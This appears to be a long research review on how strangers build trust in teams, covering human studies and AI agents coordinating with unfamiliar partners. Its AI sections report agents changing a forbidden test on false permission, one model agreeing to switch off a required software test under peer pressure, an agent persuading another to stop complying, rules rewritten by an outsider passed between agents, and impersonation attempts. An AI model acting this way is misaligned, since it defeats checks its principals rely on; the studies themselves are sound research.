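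The agents also resisted many attempts. One rejected more than 14 variations on a message with fake marks of authority. In another test, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rightly refused to believe it, but they checked by asking the account that had supposedly been taken over, and then took each other's agreement as further support. The study shows that such failures happen in realistic conditions, but not how often, because the researchers were looking for them and reported selected cases. The agents' software was also at an early stage and often broke down.

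The newer models in Zhang's experiment were harder to mislead. In some runs, the agent read that another agent had changed the forbidden test, and that the change had either gone unpunished or been reversed as a violation. In others, it read a message that falsely gave it permission to change the test. The message was supposedly from the principal, but nothing in it proved who had sent it. The table totals the runs for all three models.

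| What the agent read | Runs | Runs in which it changed the test |
|---|---|---|
| No further message | 46 | 0 |
| Another agent changed the test, without penalty | 53 | 0 |
| Another agent changed the test, and the change was reversed | 51 | 0 |
| The principal permits the change (false) | 52 | 3 |

Sol made two of the three changes, both in runs where it had full editing tools. Gemini made the other and undid it on its next turn, and Fable made none. Most of the instructions said explicitly that a peer's behaviour is not permission, but the agents also ignored their peers' example in all 30 runs without that rule. Three changes across seven repeated tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but they fit a sensible distinction between a principal's message, which would give permission if it were genuine, and another agent's example, which does not.

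Agents that refuse false permission may still be unable to tell it from genuine permission. Zhang didn't test genuine permission, and agents would probably have refused a real principal who sent the same words in the same way. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the agents that rejected the supposed owner's email also rejected every form of proof the sender offered, so an owner who really had lost access to those accounts could not have convinced them. Training can make agents more or less suspicious, but it can't enable them to verify a sender's identity from a message that contains no proof of it.

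An agent can sometimes check a factual claim without knowing who made it. When Zhang's teams of three shared a code repository and a message board, agents usually inspected the relevant code before they accepted a colleague's diagnosis. But Shekkizhar and colleagues saw no agent check a peer's factual claim against a source. Part of the difference may be that Zhang's agents could all open the same files, while Shekkizhar's kept their documents private. The sender's role matters more when the recipient can't check the claim itself.

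Messages between agents can also spread caution and error. In one of Shapira and colleagues' cases, an agent warned another that a researcher's requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and the second agent decided to stop complying. In another, an agent adopted rules that an outsider could rewrite and passed them on to a second agent without being asked. A title such as "colleague" would not have helped the recipients tell the good advice from the bad.

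### Putting something behind the title

Suppose the booking agency's agent introduces itself to the traveller's agent as an "authorised fare specialist". To justify the word "specialist", someone would have to test the booking agent at finding fares, using the same model, instructions and tools as in real bookings. The traveller's agent would need to know who ran the test and that they tested the same agent it is dealing with. If the booking agent's instructions changed, someone would have to test it again. Even a good test would establish only a minimum level of skill, as a fellow's training did for the attending surgeon. It would not show that the agent had understood this traveller's request.

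When an agent says that an agency has authorised it, the traveller's agent needs a way to confirm this without relying on the agent making the claim. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agent on a chat service could store its owner's permanent account number as well as the owner's name. They add that this is harder when agents work across many services, where a signed credential might serve the same purpose. The authorisation should also specify its limits, such as whether the agent may buy a business-class seat or only search for fares.

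Finally, somebody has to answer for mistakes, as the attending did by signing for the nurses. The agency could promise to pay for any booking that departs from the traveller's request, which would give it a reason to choose and supervise its agents carefully. In the delegation threshold, a relevant test improves the traveller's estimate of p, and a promise of compensation lowers L. Calling an agent a "fare specialist" does neither. Compensation also has limits, since refunding the fare wouldn't make up for a wedding the traveller missed because the agent booked the wrong day.

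## When do teams of strangers fail, and what prevents it?

Roles backed by training and sanctions help strangers start work, but the work can still go wrong. Studies of student teams, software projects, aircraft cockpits and operating theatres suggest that initial trust matters less than what members do next, such as whether they reply to one another, agree on standards and check work that could do harm. However, much of the evidence comes from students, and some of the best-known figures are less reliable than they seem.

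### How early trust lasts or collapses

In *Is Anybody Out There?* (1998), Jarvenpaa, Knoll and Leidner followed 75 student teams for eight weeks. Each team had four to six members, who lived in different countries and worked together by computer. Two weeks of trust-building exercises affected how members judged one another's ability, integrity and benevolence. In the early weeks, members' trust in their team depended most on their colleagues' perceived integrity and least on their perceived benevolence.

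Jarvenpaa and Leidner (1999), in *Communication and Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, examined twelve teams in detail. Trust stayed high or low throughout in some teams and rose or fell in others. Members who trusted each other early on wrote sociable, enthusiastic messages and took the initiative, but this was not enough to make trust last. The teams that kept it also gave predictable, substantive replies, moved on from socialising to organising the work and then doing it, and stayed calm when something went wrong.

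If a member promises a draft by Tuesday and then goes silent, colleagues in other countries can't see whether that person is still working, as they could in an office, and may start to doubt the other promises too. Jarvenpaa and Leidner concluded that teams spread across countries seemed to develop swift trust, but that it was very fragile. Their comparison doesn't establish causation, because people may reply more promptly when the work is already going well.

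Crisp and Jarvenpaa (2013), in *Swift Trust in Global Virtual Teams*, proposed that members who trust their colleagues at the start feel confident enough to set standards for the work and monitor whether everyone keeps to them. They proposed that these actions, which they call normative, then lead to better performance and lasting trust. Their results fitted this model. Early trust helped mainly because it led people to agree on rules and enforce them, so a team that trusted early but agreed on no rules would have gained little.

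Kanawattanachai and Yoo, in *Dynamic Nature of Trust in Virtual Teams*, found something similar in 38 four-person student teams that competed in a business simulation. Successful and unsuccessful teams began with about the same level of trust, but the successful ones were better at building and keeping it. *Toward Contextualized Theories of Trust* adds that trust's effect changes as a team ages. Early on, members who believed in their colleagues trusted the team more and thought it more cohesive. Later, trust worked indirectly, by altering how communication affected members' opinions of the team. These opinions are a weaker test than results, because a team can feel close and still produce a poor report.

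### What familiar teams do better

Another way to find out what strangers lack is to compare them with people who have worked together before. Huckman, Staats and Upton (2009), in *Team Familiarity, Role Experience, and Performance*, did this with the personnel records of an Indian software company. They measured a team's familiarity as the average number of times each member had worked with each of the others. Huckman and Staats (2013), in *The Hidden Benefits of Keeping Teams Intact*, identify the company as Wipro and report that the sample covered 1,004 projects and 11,376 employees, with a three-year history of who had worked with whom. When familiarity was 50% higher, the software had 19% fewer defects and projects deviated from their budgets by 30% less.

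Years in a particular role consistently predicted how well a team did, but years at the company did not. This supports the idea that people can carry a role from one team to the next. Role experience did not replace familiarity with colleagues, though, which also helped. Huckman and Staats suggest that familiar teams already know who has which information, and when and how to talk to one another. Strangers have to spend part of the project finding this out. In a second study at Wipro, teams whose members had diverse experience generally did worse, but very familiar teams benefited from the diversity.

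The company didn't assign people to teams at random. Managers may have kept successful groups together, in which case good performance would have produced some of the familiarity. The figures also don't measure the step from strangers to acquaintances, since familiarity that starts at zero can't rise by 50%.

Shared history also varies in value. *Unpacking Team Familiarity*, another study of a large Indian software firm, found that people gained significantly more from having worked together in one place than at a distance. Teams may also become too familiar. Huckman and Staats describe a study of professional basketball in which familiar teams made fewer bad passes, but the most familiar ones made more errors, perhaps because opponents had learned to predict them.

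### Accidents on a crew's first day

Huckman and Staats also repeat the statistic that 73% of commercial aviation incidents occur on a crew's first day of flying together. It comes from a 1994 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers*. The report covered 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 that involved crew errors. The NTSB knew whether the captain and first officer were on their first day together in only 15 of these accidents, and in 11 of those 15 (73%) they were. It knew whether the crew were on their first flight together in 16 accidents, and in seven of those (44%) they were.

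So the figure covers only 15 serious accidents, not aviation incidents in general. It also lacks a base rate, the share of all flights that crews make on their first day together. If crews made 73% of all flights on their first day together, about 73% of accidents would happen on those days even if they were no more dangerous than others.

Call the base rate q. The accident rate on first days, divided by the rate on later days, is

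(11/q) ÷ (4/(1 − q)).

| Share of all flights on a crew's first day (assumed) | Accident rate on first days compared with later days |
|---|---|
| 25% | 8.3 times as high |
| 50% | 2.8 times as high |
| 73% | The same |

If crews stayed together for four days and then split up, about 25% of flights would be first-day flights. But with only 15 accidents, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of accidents on first days runs from about 45% to 92%, so chance could explain the result if nearly half of all flights were first-day flights. The 22 accidents with no record of the pairing could also change the observed share, particularly if investigators tended to note that a crew was new when they already suspected that it mattered.

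A NASA study that Huckman and Staats mention is more helpful because it compared crews with each other. Tired crews who knew each other made about half as many errors as rested crews who did not. The tired crews had just finished a trip together, so a few days of shared work may have been enough to outweigh the fatigue. Together, the two studies make it likely that new crews run a higher risk, but they don't show how much higher.

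### When roles and understanding collapse together

On 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who arrive by parachute, landed near a forest fire at Mann Gulch in Montana, where a fire guard joined them. They expected a routine fire that they could control by ten the next morning. Within two hours, thirteen of the sixteen were dead or fatally burned. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (1993), the organisational theorist Karl Weick used Norman Maclean's history of the disaster to examine why the crew stopped working as a team.

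The fire crossed the gulch and cut the men off from the river. Their foreman, Wagner Dodge, turned them round and led them uphill, then told them to drop their heavy tools. With the flames about to catch up, Dodge lit a second fire in the grass ahead, stepped into the burnt patch and called to the others to lie down there too, but nobody did. Dodge survived in the ashes, and two others escaped through a gap in the rocks at the top of the slope.

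Weick argues that the men lost their understanding of the situation and their organisation at the same time, and that each loss made the other worse. The fire no longer behaved like one they knew how to fight. An order to drop their tools implied that they were no longer firefighters, and an order to lie down in a fire made no sense coming from a foreman. Without their roles, they were no longer a group that could work out together what was happening, and each man ran to save himself.

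Many of the crew hardly knew Dodge, their foreman, and knowing him better might have helped. But few firefighters of the time had heard of an escape fire, and even an old friend of his might have refused to lie down in one. Obeying a wrong order would have killed them, so the delegation threshold was near certainty. Dodge's title could make them that sure of the orders foremen usually give, but not of this one.

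Weick suggests that such groups hold together better if each member can picture everyone's role and take over a missing one, and if members report honestly what they see and take one another's reports seriously. These inferences are reasonable, but they come from a single disaster, reconstructed decades later, and nobody can ask the men who ran why they ran.

A team can also fail because its roles are too rigid. Thommes (2021), in *Team adaptation in dynamic environments*, recounts the death of Elaine Bromiley, a healthy 37-year-old who went into hospital for routine sinus surgery in 2005. After the anaesthetic she could not breathe, and three doctors kept trying to put a tube down her throat. Nurses recognised the emergency, brought in the equipment for opening an airway through the neck, and told the doctors they had called intensive care for a bed, but the doctors used neither the equipment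 nor the bed. Later, nurses who doubted the decision to let her wake up naturally did not know how to raise it.

### The case against high initial trust

A little less trust might help when people accept one another's work too readily. Thommes tested this with 136 psychology students in 40 teams. Each team had to respond to fires at the lowest cost. Its members played roles such as fire commander, police officer and chemical specialist, and each had information that the others lacked. After training the students individually, the researchers gave them false feedback. In the high-trust condition, they said that everyone had done well on a test of their role. In the low-trust condition, they told each student that at least one teammate had made several mistakes.

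Every team then worked through two routine scenarios and two that included something new, such as a bomb threat. Assistants scored recordings of the discussions, giving a team one point for stating a fact, two for connecting facts and three for proposing a new idea or strategy. Teams in the low-trust condition scored higher. More thorough discussion was associated with better decisions in the unfamiliar scenarios but not in the routine ones. Thommes concludes that low swift trust, meaning limited confidence rather than suspicion of bad intentions, can make temporary teams think harder when they need to.

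In the unfamiliar scenarios, low trust had a small, indirect benefit. Low-trust teams discussed more thoroughly (the correlation between being in the high-trust condition and the discussion score was −0.39), and teams that discussed more thoroughly performed better. But low-trust teams did not perform noticeably better than the rest (the correlation with performance was only 0.02).

The experiment may not have changed trust. When the students rated their trust after the first practice task, the low-trust teams averaged 5.56 out of 7 and the high-trust teams 5.37, a difference that was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the one intended. Thommes suggests that working together had already corrected the students' first beliefs. Partway through, the experimenter also told the low-trust teams to check their calculations more carefully, and this instruction may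 have produced some of the extra discussion. If so, that would help anyone running a team, because it is easier to ask people to check than to make them trust each other less.

Thommes describes two earlier studies with broadly similar results. In one, virtual teams primed to distrust did better on unfamiliar tasks and no differently on routine ones. In the other, Langfred studied self-managing teams of business students and found that members monitored one another more in teams with less trust. Monitoring improved performance in teams whose members worked very independently and harmed it in the others.

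Miles (2016), in *Trust Development and Performance in Self-Managed Teams*, observed that Crisp and Jarvenpaa had not looked closely at teams that quickly trusted incompetent members. Miles followed 96 teams of five business students through four assignments in 15 weeks. Each extra point of average trust after the first assignment, on a five-point scale, predicted a mark about half a point lower on the second, on a seven-point scale, after controlling for the first mark and for members' ability and attendance. Teams with more early trust also did worse over the whole project.

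The students seem to have been slow to learn from their results. The quality of their work had no detectable effect on how much they trusted one another afterwards, though they trusted one another less when some members had contributed much more than others. After the first assignment, trust still partly reflected how trusting each student was by nature and how many teammates came from the same country.

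However, Miles found the link between trust and the second mark in a supplementary analysis, after several of the original predictions had failed. Trust later in the project did not predict the next mark on its own. After the first assignment, 98% of the variation in trust was between members of the same team. The teams therefore hardly differed in how trusting they were, and a result based on such small differences could easily be due to chance.

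A much larger body of evidence weighs against these studies. *Trust and Team Performance* (De Jong, Dirks and Gillespie, 2016) combined 112 studies of 7,763 teams and found a correlation of 0.30 between trust within a team and its performance. The link remained after controlling for past performance, so it isn't only a result of success increasing trust. It was stronger in teams whose members depended more on one another's work and differed more in skill and authority.

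That last result may help explain why trust made so little difference for Miles's students, who could split up an assignment and do the parts separately. Trust could also do harm in particular cases even though its average effect is positive. Many of the teams in the meta-analysis had worked together long enough to find out who deserved trust, whereas a high trust rating after one meeting is partly guesswork. The evidence supports treating the first piece of work as a test and checking it properly before relying on the next, but it doesn't justify making strangers suspicious of each other.

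### Do briefings and checklists help?

Members of a new team can tell each other at the start who they are, what they plan to do and what might go wrong. The World Health Organization's 19-item surgical safety checklist makes this routine. Staff go through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. They confirm the patient's identity and the operation, introduce themselves by name and role, and discuss the problems they expect. In the Bromiley case, a discussion beforehand might have settled when to stop trying to insert the breathing tube.

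*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, and deaths fell by almost half. Ontario then pressed its hospitals to adopt checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after in 101 of those hospitals and found no significant effect.

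| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

The Ontario study was big enough to detect a large effect. Its 95% confidence interval for the odds of death after the checklist was introduced, relative to before, was 0.80 to 1.03. The checklist could have cut the odds by up to a fifth or raised them slightly, but a fall of almost half is very unlikely.

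One likely reason for the difference is how the hospitals introduced the checklist. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local teams taught their colleagues how to use it. Even there, the share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose only from 34% to 57%. Ontario's hospitals had to report publicly how often they used a checklist, and they reported nearly always using one. But staff can tick the boxes without stopping to listen, and three months may have been too short for habits to change.

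Some of the first study's effect may not have come from the checklist. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements, or the knowledge that researchers were watching, could have contributed. Its patients also had more to gain, because deaths at the start were twice as common as in Ontario. In the four hospitals in richer countries, complications fell significantly but deaths did not. The first study also had staff looking for complications in its eight hospitals, while the Ontario study relied on administrative records, which can miss them.

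A Norwegian trial by Haugen and colleagues (2015) supplied the missing comparison by introducing the checklist to surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So a checklist can prevent harm when staff use it properly, but requiring one doesn't ensure that they will. None of these trials measured the effect of the introductions and discussion separately from that of the other items, such as giving antibiotics on time, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from helping strangers work together.

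Airlines address the same problem with crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, divide up work and challenge a colleague's mistake. The US General Accounting Office analysed 169 accidents involving major airlines between 1983 and 1995. Pilots' performance was a partial cause of about 30% of them, and in at least a third of those, about 15 accidents, the pilots had not used these methods correctly. That is a reason to take the training seriously, but the evidence has the same gap as the first-day figure, because nobody knows how often pilots failed to use the methods correctly on flights that landed safely.

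### Conditions for failure

| Teams of strangers are more likely to fail when... | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| members reply unpredictably, or never agree on standards and enforce them | Moderate. Several studies agree, but nearly all the teams were students. |
| members don't know who has which knowledge | Moderate. The sample of software projects is large, but managers chose the teams, and the explanation is an inference. |
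| they face a serious hazard on their first day together | Suggestive. The accident data cover 15 cases without a base rate, though a NASA comparison points the same way. |
| events no longer fit the roles that members brought with them | Weak. It rests mainly on one disaster, described in detail. |
| they accept one another's work unchecked on an unfamiliar task | Weak to moderate. The student experiments support checking more clearly than they support low trust. |
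| someone sees a danger but can't get the others to act | Moderate that it happens. Trials of checklists, one remedy, have had mixed results. |

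## How well do AI agents work with partners they have never met?

Researchers began designing programs that could cooperate with strangers long before agents ran on language models. Some built agents that could identify what kind of partner they had, while others tried to train agents out of habits that only their usual partners would understand. Today's best models do well in the cooperative games used as tests in this research, even when paired with models from other companies. On less structured tasks, such as writing software, two agents have often done worse than one agent doing the whole job, and weak ability explains only part of the difference.

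### Ad hoc teamwork

In ad hoc teamwork, agents share a goal but have had no chance to agree on a plan. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, gave the example of strangers rushing to help a badly hurt cyclist in a foreign park. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the cyclist's breathing, but nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and not everyone speaks the same language. Stone and colleagues challenged other researchers to build an agent that could join such a group and cooperate with whoever was in it.

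The designer of an ad hoc teammate controls only that one agent, since the others may be old programs that nobody can change. Stone and colleagues therefore proposed testing the agent by substitution. The tester takes a team that can do the task, replaces a random member with the new agent, and records the team's score. After many teams and tasks, the better of two ad hoc teammates is the one whose teams scored more in total.

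An agent working with an unfamiliar partner sometimes has to give up an immediate gain. In a case Stone and Kraus analysed, two agents take turns pulling the arms of a three-armed slot machine. The first agent knows what each arm pays on average. Its partner can pull only the two worse arms and learns about them by watching. The first agent can expect to gain most now by pulling the best arm, but pulling another may teach its partner which of the two worse arms to choose.

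### Working out what kind of partner it is

Stone and colleagues compared a good ad hoc teammate to a toolbox, with a tool for each class of partner and a way to identify the partner's class. The type-based method applies this idea in three steps, and the agent repeats the last two as the work goes on.

1. List the types of partner the agent might meet, describe how each behaves, and give each a starting probability.
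2. After each action by the partner, raise the probability of the types that were likely to act that way and lower the others.
3. Choose the response with the best average result, weighting each type by its probability.

Suppose the traveller's agent asks the agency's agent about fares and can find out afterwards whether each report was right. It allows for two types: careful partners, who are right 90% of the time, and careless ones, who are right 60% of the time. It starts at even odds. A careless partner is wrong 40% of the time and a careful one 10%, so after one wrong report the probability that the partner is careless is

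(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.80.

Three correct reports from a new partner are weaker evidence that it is careful, because a careless partner that is right 60% of the time will still get three in a row right about 22% of the time, compared with 73% for a careful one.

| Reports so far | Chance that the partner is careful | Chance that the next report is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% |
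| One wrong | 20% | 66% |
| Three right | 77% | 83% |
| One wrong, then three right | 46% | 74% |

If a wrong report does four times as much harm as a right one does good, the delegation threshold is 0.80. The traveller's agent should then check the first report. If the first three reports were right, it could rely on the fourth without checking it.

The method can go wrong when no type on its list matches the partner. If the partner is right 30% of the time, the agent soon becomes almost certain that the partner is careless, but still expects 60% of its reports to be right. If the partner is right 99% of the time, the agent will underestimate it, because the best type on the list is right only 90% of the time. However long this partner's record, the agent could not justify relying on it for the booking with the €90 change fee, where p had to exceed 0.90. A partner may also be reliable only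 on easy questions. After ten right answers to easy questions, the agent would be 98% sure that the partner was careful, and could greatly overestimate its chance of answering a hard eleventh question correctly. More types would help, but the agent would then need more evidence to tell them apart.

Researchers now often generate the partners by computer. *JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for this work, describes a cycle of creating varied teammates, training an agent with them, and testing it with new ones. Variety in training doesn't guarantee success. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tested agents that adapt from their interaction history without further training. They often did worse than simple random baselines when paired with truly unfamiliar teammates.

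### Training without private conventions

An agent using the type-based method needs time to observe its partner. In zero-shot coordination, two agents trained separately by different developers must cooperate from their first move. The developers may agree beforehand on a general training method, but not on how to play the particular game.

The obvious way to train a cooperative agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. The copies tend to settle on arbitrary conventions that work well with each other but fail with anyone else. Researchers test for this with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Other-Play, one of the best-known remedies, uses the symmetries of the game, but the developer has to identify them first. For example, if swapping red and blue would leave a game unchanged, a signal that depends on the choice of red is arbitrary, and the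 training discourages it.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a small game that shows why a missing convention matters. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall so that Bob can see the animal. Either player can also end the game for a point or less.

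If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability q, and always guesses, the light earns 10q − 10(1 − q) points on average. Removing the wall earns a certain 5. The light is therefore better only if

20q − 10 > 5, so q > 0.75.

With no agreement about what the light means, q is about 0.5, and Alice should remove the wall.

In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and switched the light on to mean "cat", while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took it to mean "dog". In its written reasoning, each model treated its own choice as the usual or natural one. The pair had no shared convention, and the models also failed to account for that. General ability alone doesn't explain the second failure, because two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually chose the safe strategy. When Hayler and colleagues gave the models a shared written statement of general principles for coordination,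 the models consistently took the safe 5 points.

### Newer models in cooperative games

Newer models do much better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents up to two hours to write a program that would play a cooperative game with an unknown partner. Each agent could test its program only against itself. The researchers then paired the program with one from a separate run. One of the games was Overcooked V2, in which two players run a kitchen. The table gives average scores in a kitchen where the players must form a convention during the game.

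| How the players were developed | Both players from the same run | Players from separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 145 | −81 |
| Other-Play | 121 | −3 |
| Program by GPT-6 Astra | 161 | 155 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 174 | 172 |

Programs by different models also worked well together, and Astra's and Fable's made the best mixed pair. Programs by weaker models scored lower, so ability matters in this game. The models may have read about the game during training, but Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the agents also did well in two new kitchens.

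Conventions still mattered in Hanabi, a card game in which players give one another limited hints about their cards. Fable's programs averaged 14.9 points with a bot that followed a set of human conventions. When Fable had a written description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.3, closing most of the gap to the 21.1 that the bot scored with a copy of itself.

Working with strangers is easier in these games than in most work because the rules are known, the players share one score, and the agents had two hours to prepare. The models were not running while their programs played, so the experiment shows that they can design a robust strategy in advance. It did not test whether they can resolve a misunderstanding by message halfway through a job.

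### Two agents with half a map each

In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) directly tested how agents work together through conversation. They gave two agents the same six-by-six maze with different squares hidden on each agent's map. The agents had up to 50 turns to find a route and had to agree on every move. They could write their messages however they liked.

The researchers tested each of 32 models in three ways: alone with the full map, alone with both partial maps, and paired with a copy of itself. This separated the ability to solve mazes from the ability to work together. About half the models were nearly perfect with the full map. Roughly a third did significantly worse when they had to combine two partial maps, and almost all did worse when working with a copy of themselves.

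In one failed run, a copy of Grok 3 gave the row before the column, and its partner read the column first. The coordinates of the start and the goal were the same in either order, so they didn't reveal the mistake. The first agent had also described a square wrongly. Both kinds of mistake are easy to miss when nobody has said how the coordinates work.

Changing who spoke first gave the best evidence that conventions were a large part of the problem. When OpenAI's o3 worked with the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 if the weaker model did, where 1 means reaching the goal. A single opening message from o3 also helped two weak agents that then finished the maze without it. o3 had seen only its own partial map, so it couldn't have told them the route. Its message mainly explained how to name the squares. Bringing o3 in later helped less, partly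 because it tended to copy the style its partner was already using.

Longer messages don't always help. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) used a later version of the maze test in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They found that GPT-5.4-nano solved over 85% of mazes when it had the full map, but two copies exchanging full responses solved almost none. The researchers tried replacing conversation with the probability that each move was right.

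Their mathematical argument shows what an answer without a probability can leave out. Suppose a yes-or-no answer depends on three coin flips, a, b and c, each worth +1 or −1. Alice sees a and c, and Bob sees b. The probability that "yes" is right is

0.5 + 0.20a + 0.15ab + 0.10abc.

If a is +1, Alice's first estimate is 0.70, because the terms that involve Bob's flip average out to zero. If Alice says only "yes", Bob's estimate becomes 0.85 or 0.55, depending on b. Bob says "yes" in both cases, so Alice never learns b. When b is −1 and c is +1, the true probability is 0.45, so "yes" is the wrong choice. Two agents that exchange only yes-or-no answers choose wrongly in a quarter of all cases. If Bob gives his probability instead, Alice can work out b and then the exact probability.

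This works only if the probabilities are accurate, and the models' own estimates often helped no more than naming a move. After Shi and colleagues trained a small program to correct the estimates, the success rate at least doubled. For GPT-5.4-nano, though, a crude rule worked about as well. Whenever the model preferred to go up or left, the rule replaced its answer with an even split between down and right. One of those two directions was correct 97% of the time. Much of that model's improvement therefore came from correcting its poor judgement about mazes rather than from better communication. For GPT-5, the trained program did slightly better than the crude rule.

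### Two agents working on the same code

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, working in its own copy of the code. The features were compatible but often required changes to the same parts of the program. The agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and tested both features.

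Pairs of GPT-5 agents and pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, with one agent each writing one of two features, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that wrote both. According to the later conference version by Khatua and colleagues, pairs of the best models failed about half the time even when each agent could build its own feature alone, so weak programming was not the main reason. Pairs of human programmers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, compared with three out of ten for the agents, which shows that the tasks could be done when the work was split.

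The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, but their success rate was about the same when they could not communicate. Messages did help them avoid editing the same lines. Pairs that sent a plan in the first turn had conflicting edits 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the rest. But agents that had agreed on which lines to change could still write code that didn't work together, as in one case where they never discussed what values their code should use.

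Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed runs. They attributed 26% of the failures to communication problems, such as unanswered questions, and 32% to promises that were broken or could not be checked. In the other 42%, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, but the partner carried on as if it had not. More communication or a better shared vocabulary would not obviously prevent these failures, since the message was already clear. The partner needed to remember it and adjust its own work.

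*Relic* (2026) tests a system for organising agents while keeping the model the same. On 47 of these tasks, one Claude Opus 4.6 agent succeeded 26 times, an ordinary pair 13 times and a pair using Relic 28 times. Better organisation therefore recovered what the ordinary pair had lost, without a change of model. However, Relic aims to build lasting organisational capability, so its success may not carry over to a team that exists for one job.

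Small differences in such tests mean little. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) found that two set-ups that should have performed alike differed by 10 percentage points in one experiment and by none in a repeat. The spread in that study reached 18 points, which is larger than the gains reported for seven of ten recent systems for coordinating agents. Relic's 32-point advantage over an ordinary pair is well above that spread, but it beat a single agent by only two tasks.

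### Taxonomies of failure

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) classified failures across seven popular systems for running teams of agents into 14 types in three groups. According to the conference version, they developed the categories by studying 150 recorded runs, and the annotators agreed closely on how to apply them (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of failures in an early version of the data, and *LumiMAS* (2025) describes some of the individual types.

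| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.8% | An agent disregards a requirement of the task |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | An agent withholds information or ignores a colleague's |
| Verification | 21.3% | The team doesn't check its result adequately |

More than a third of the failures arose between agents, but the largest group concerned how people had set up the system and its tasks. Agents that had worked together before could have failed in the same way. The figures give each group's share of the failures, not how often teams fail. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models alone would not remove all these problems, because capable individuals can fail in a badly designed organisation.

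The taxonomy covers teams whose agents share a task and a designer. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own principal and private documents, and needed 20 types, in four groups, to classify the failures. Many of the new types were communication failures in which an agent did not find or use a partner at all. Agents could look up their peers in a directory, but often contacted none of them unless the task said that a peer held a missing document. One agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, although a peer it had never contacted had the file. Lead agents also handed in work before their peers had replied, more often in larger teams.

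Such failures may not show in the final result, and working out which agent caused a failure is even harder than detecting it. In one negotiation, two agents filed matching agreements for $24,000 that passed all ten checks, but one agent had revealed information its principal wanted kept secret.

### When a partner causes a problem

Current models have improved at some parts of teamwork much more than others. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 240 tasks. To rule out weak ability as an explanation for low scores, the study scored each model only on tasks it could solve alone with all the facts. Each model then worked in a small team, once with a well-behaved teammate and again with one that caused a problem, such as withholding a fact or demanding an unsafe shortcut. Every model scored lower with the problem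 teammate, by 20 to 47 percentage points.

The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic refused unsafe shortcuts in at least 93% of the tests, but passed only 45% of the tests in which a teammate became upset and stopped sharing information. In negotiations, they asked about the teammate's needs 99% of the time, but when the teammate applied pressure, they accepted a worse split of the resources 81% of the time. The loss was often small, since these deals still achieved 95% of the best possible combined value on average.

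Models often failed to help a teammate because they didn't notice that help was needed. In one task, a supplier announced that its prices would rise on Monday. A colleague on leave had planned an £18,640 order, which GPT-6 Astra found and placed early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice but protected only its own orders. In another task, Opus noticed a problem on a colleague's list that Astra missed. Across all 19 models, only 12% of failures to take the initiative came after the model had recognised the need. But in disputes and safety tasks, most failures came after the model had recognised the problem, so a reminder to look for problems would help less there.

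A model can be more likely to break a rule when more teammates support doing so. When one teammate asked Opus 5.5 to approve switching off a required software test, it agreed in 22% of runs. When four or more supported the request, it agreed in 43% to 48%, although the rule was the same and the extra teammates gave no new reason to break it. Astra refused the request every time.

### What common training provides

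Two copies of one AI model have identical training, so they will often read an ambiguous instruction the same way without discussing it. They have far more in common than two riggers who meet on a film set and share the vocabulary and habits of their trade. In the game with the cat and the dog, Gemini 3 Pro always chose the same meaning for the light without being told which to use, so it could coordinate with itself. In the maze experiments, the odds of a disagreement were 40% lower when both agents ran on the same model.

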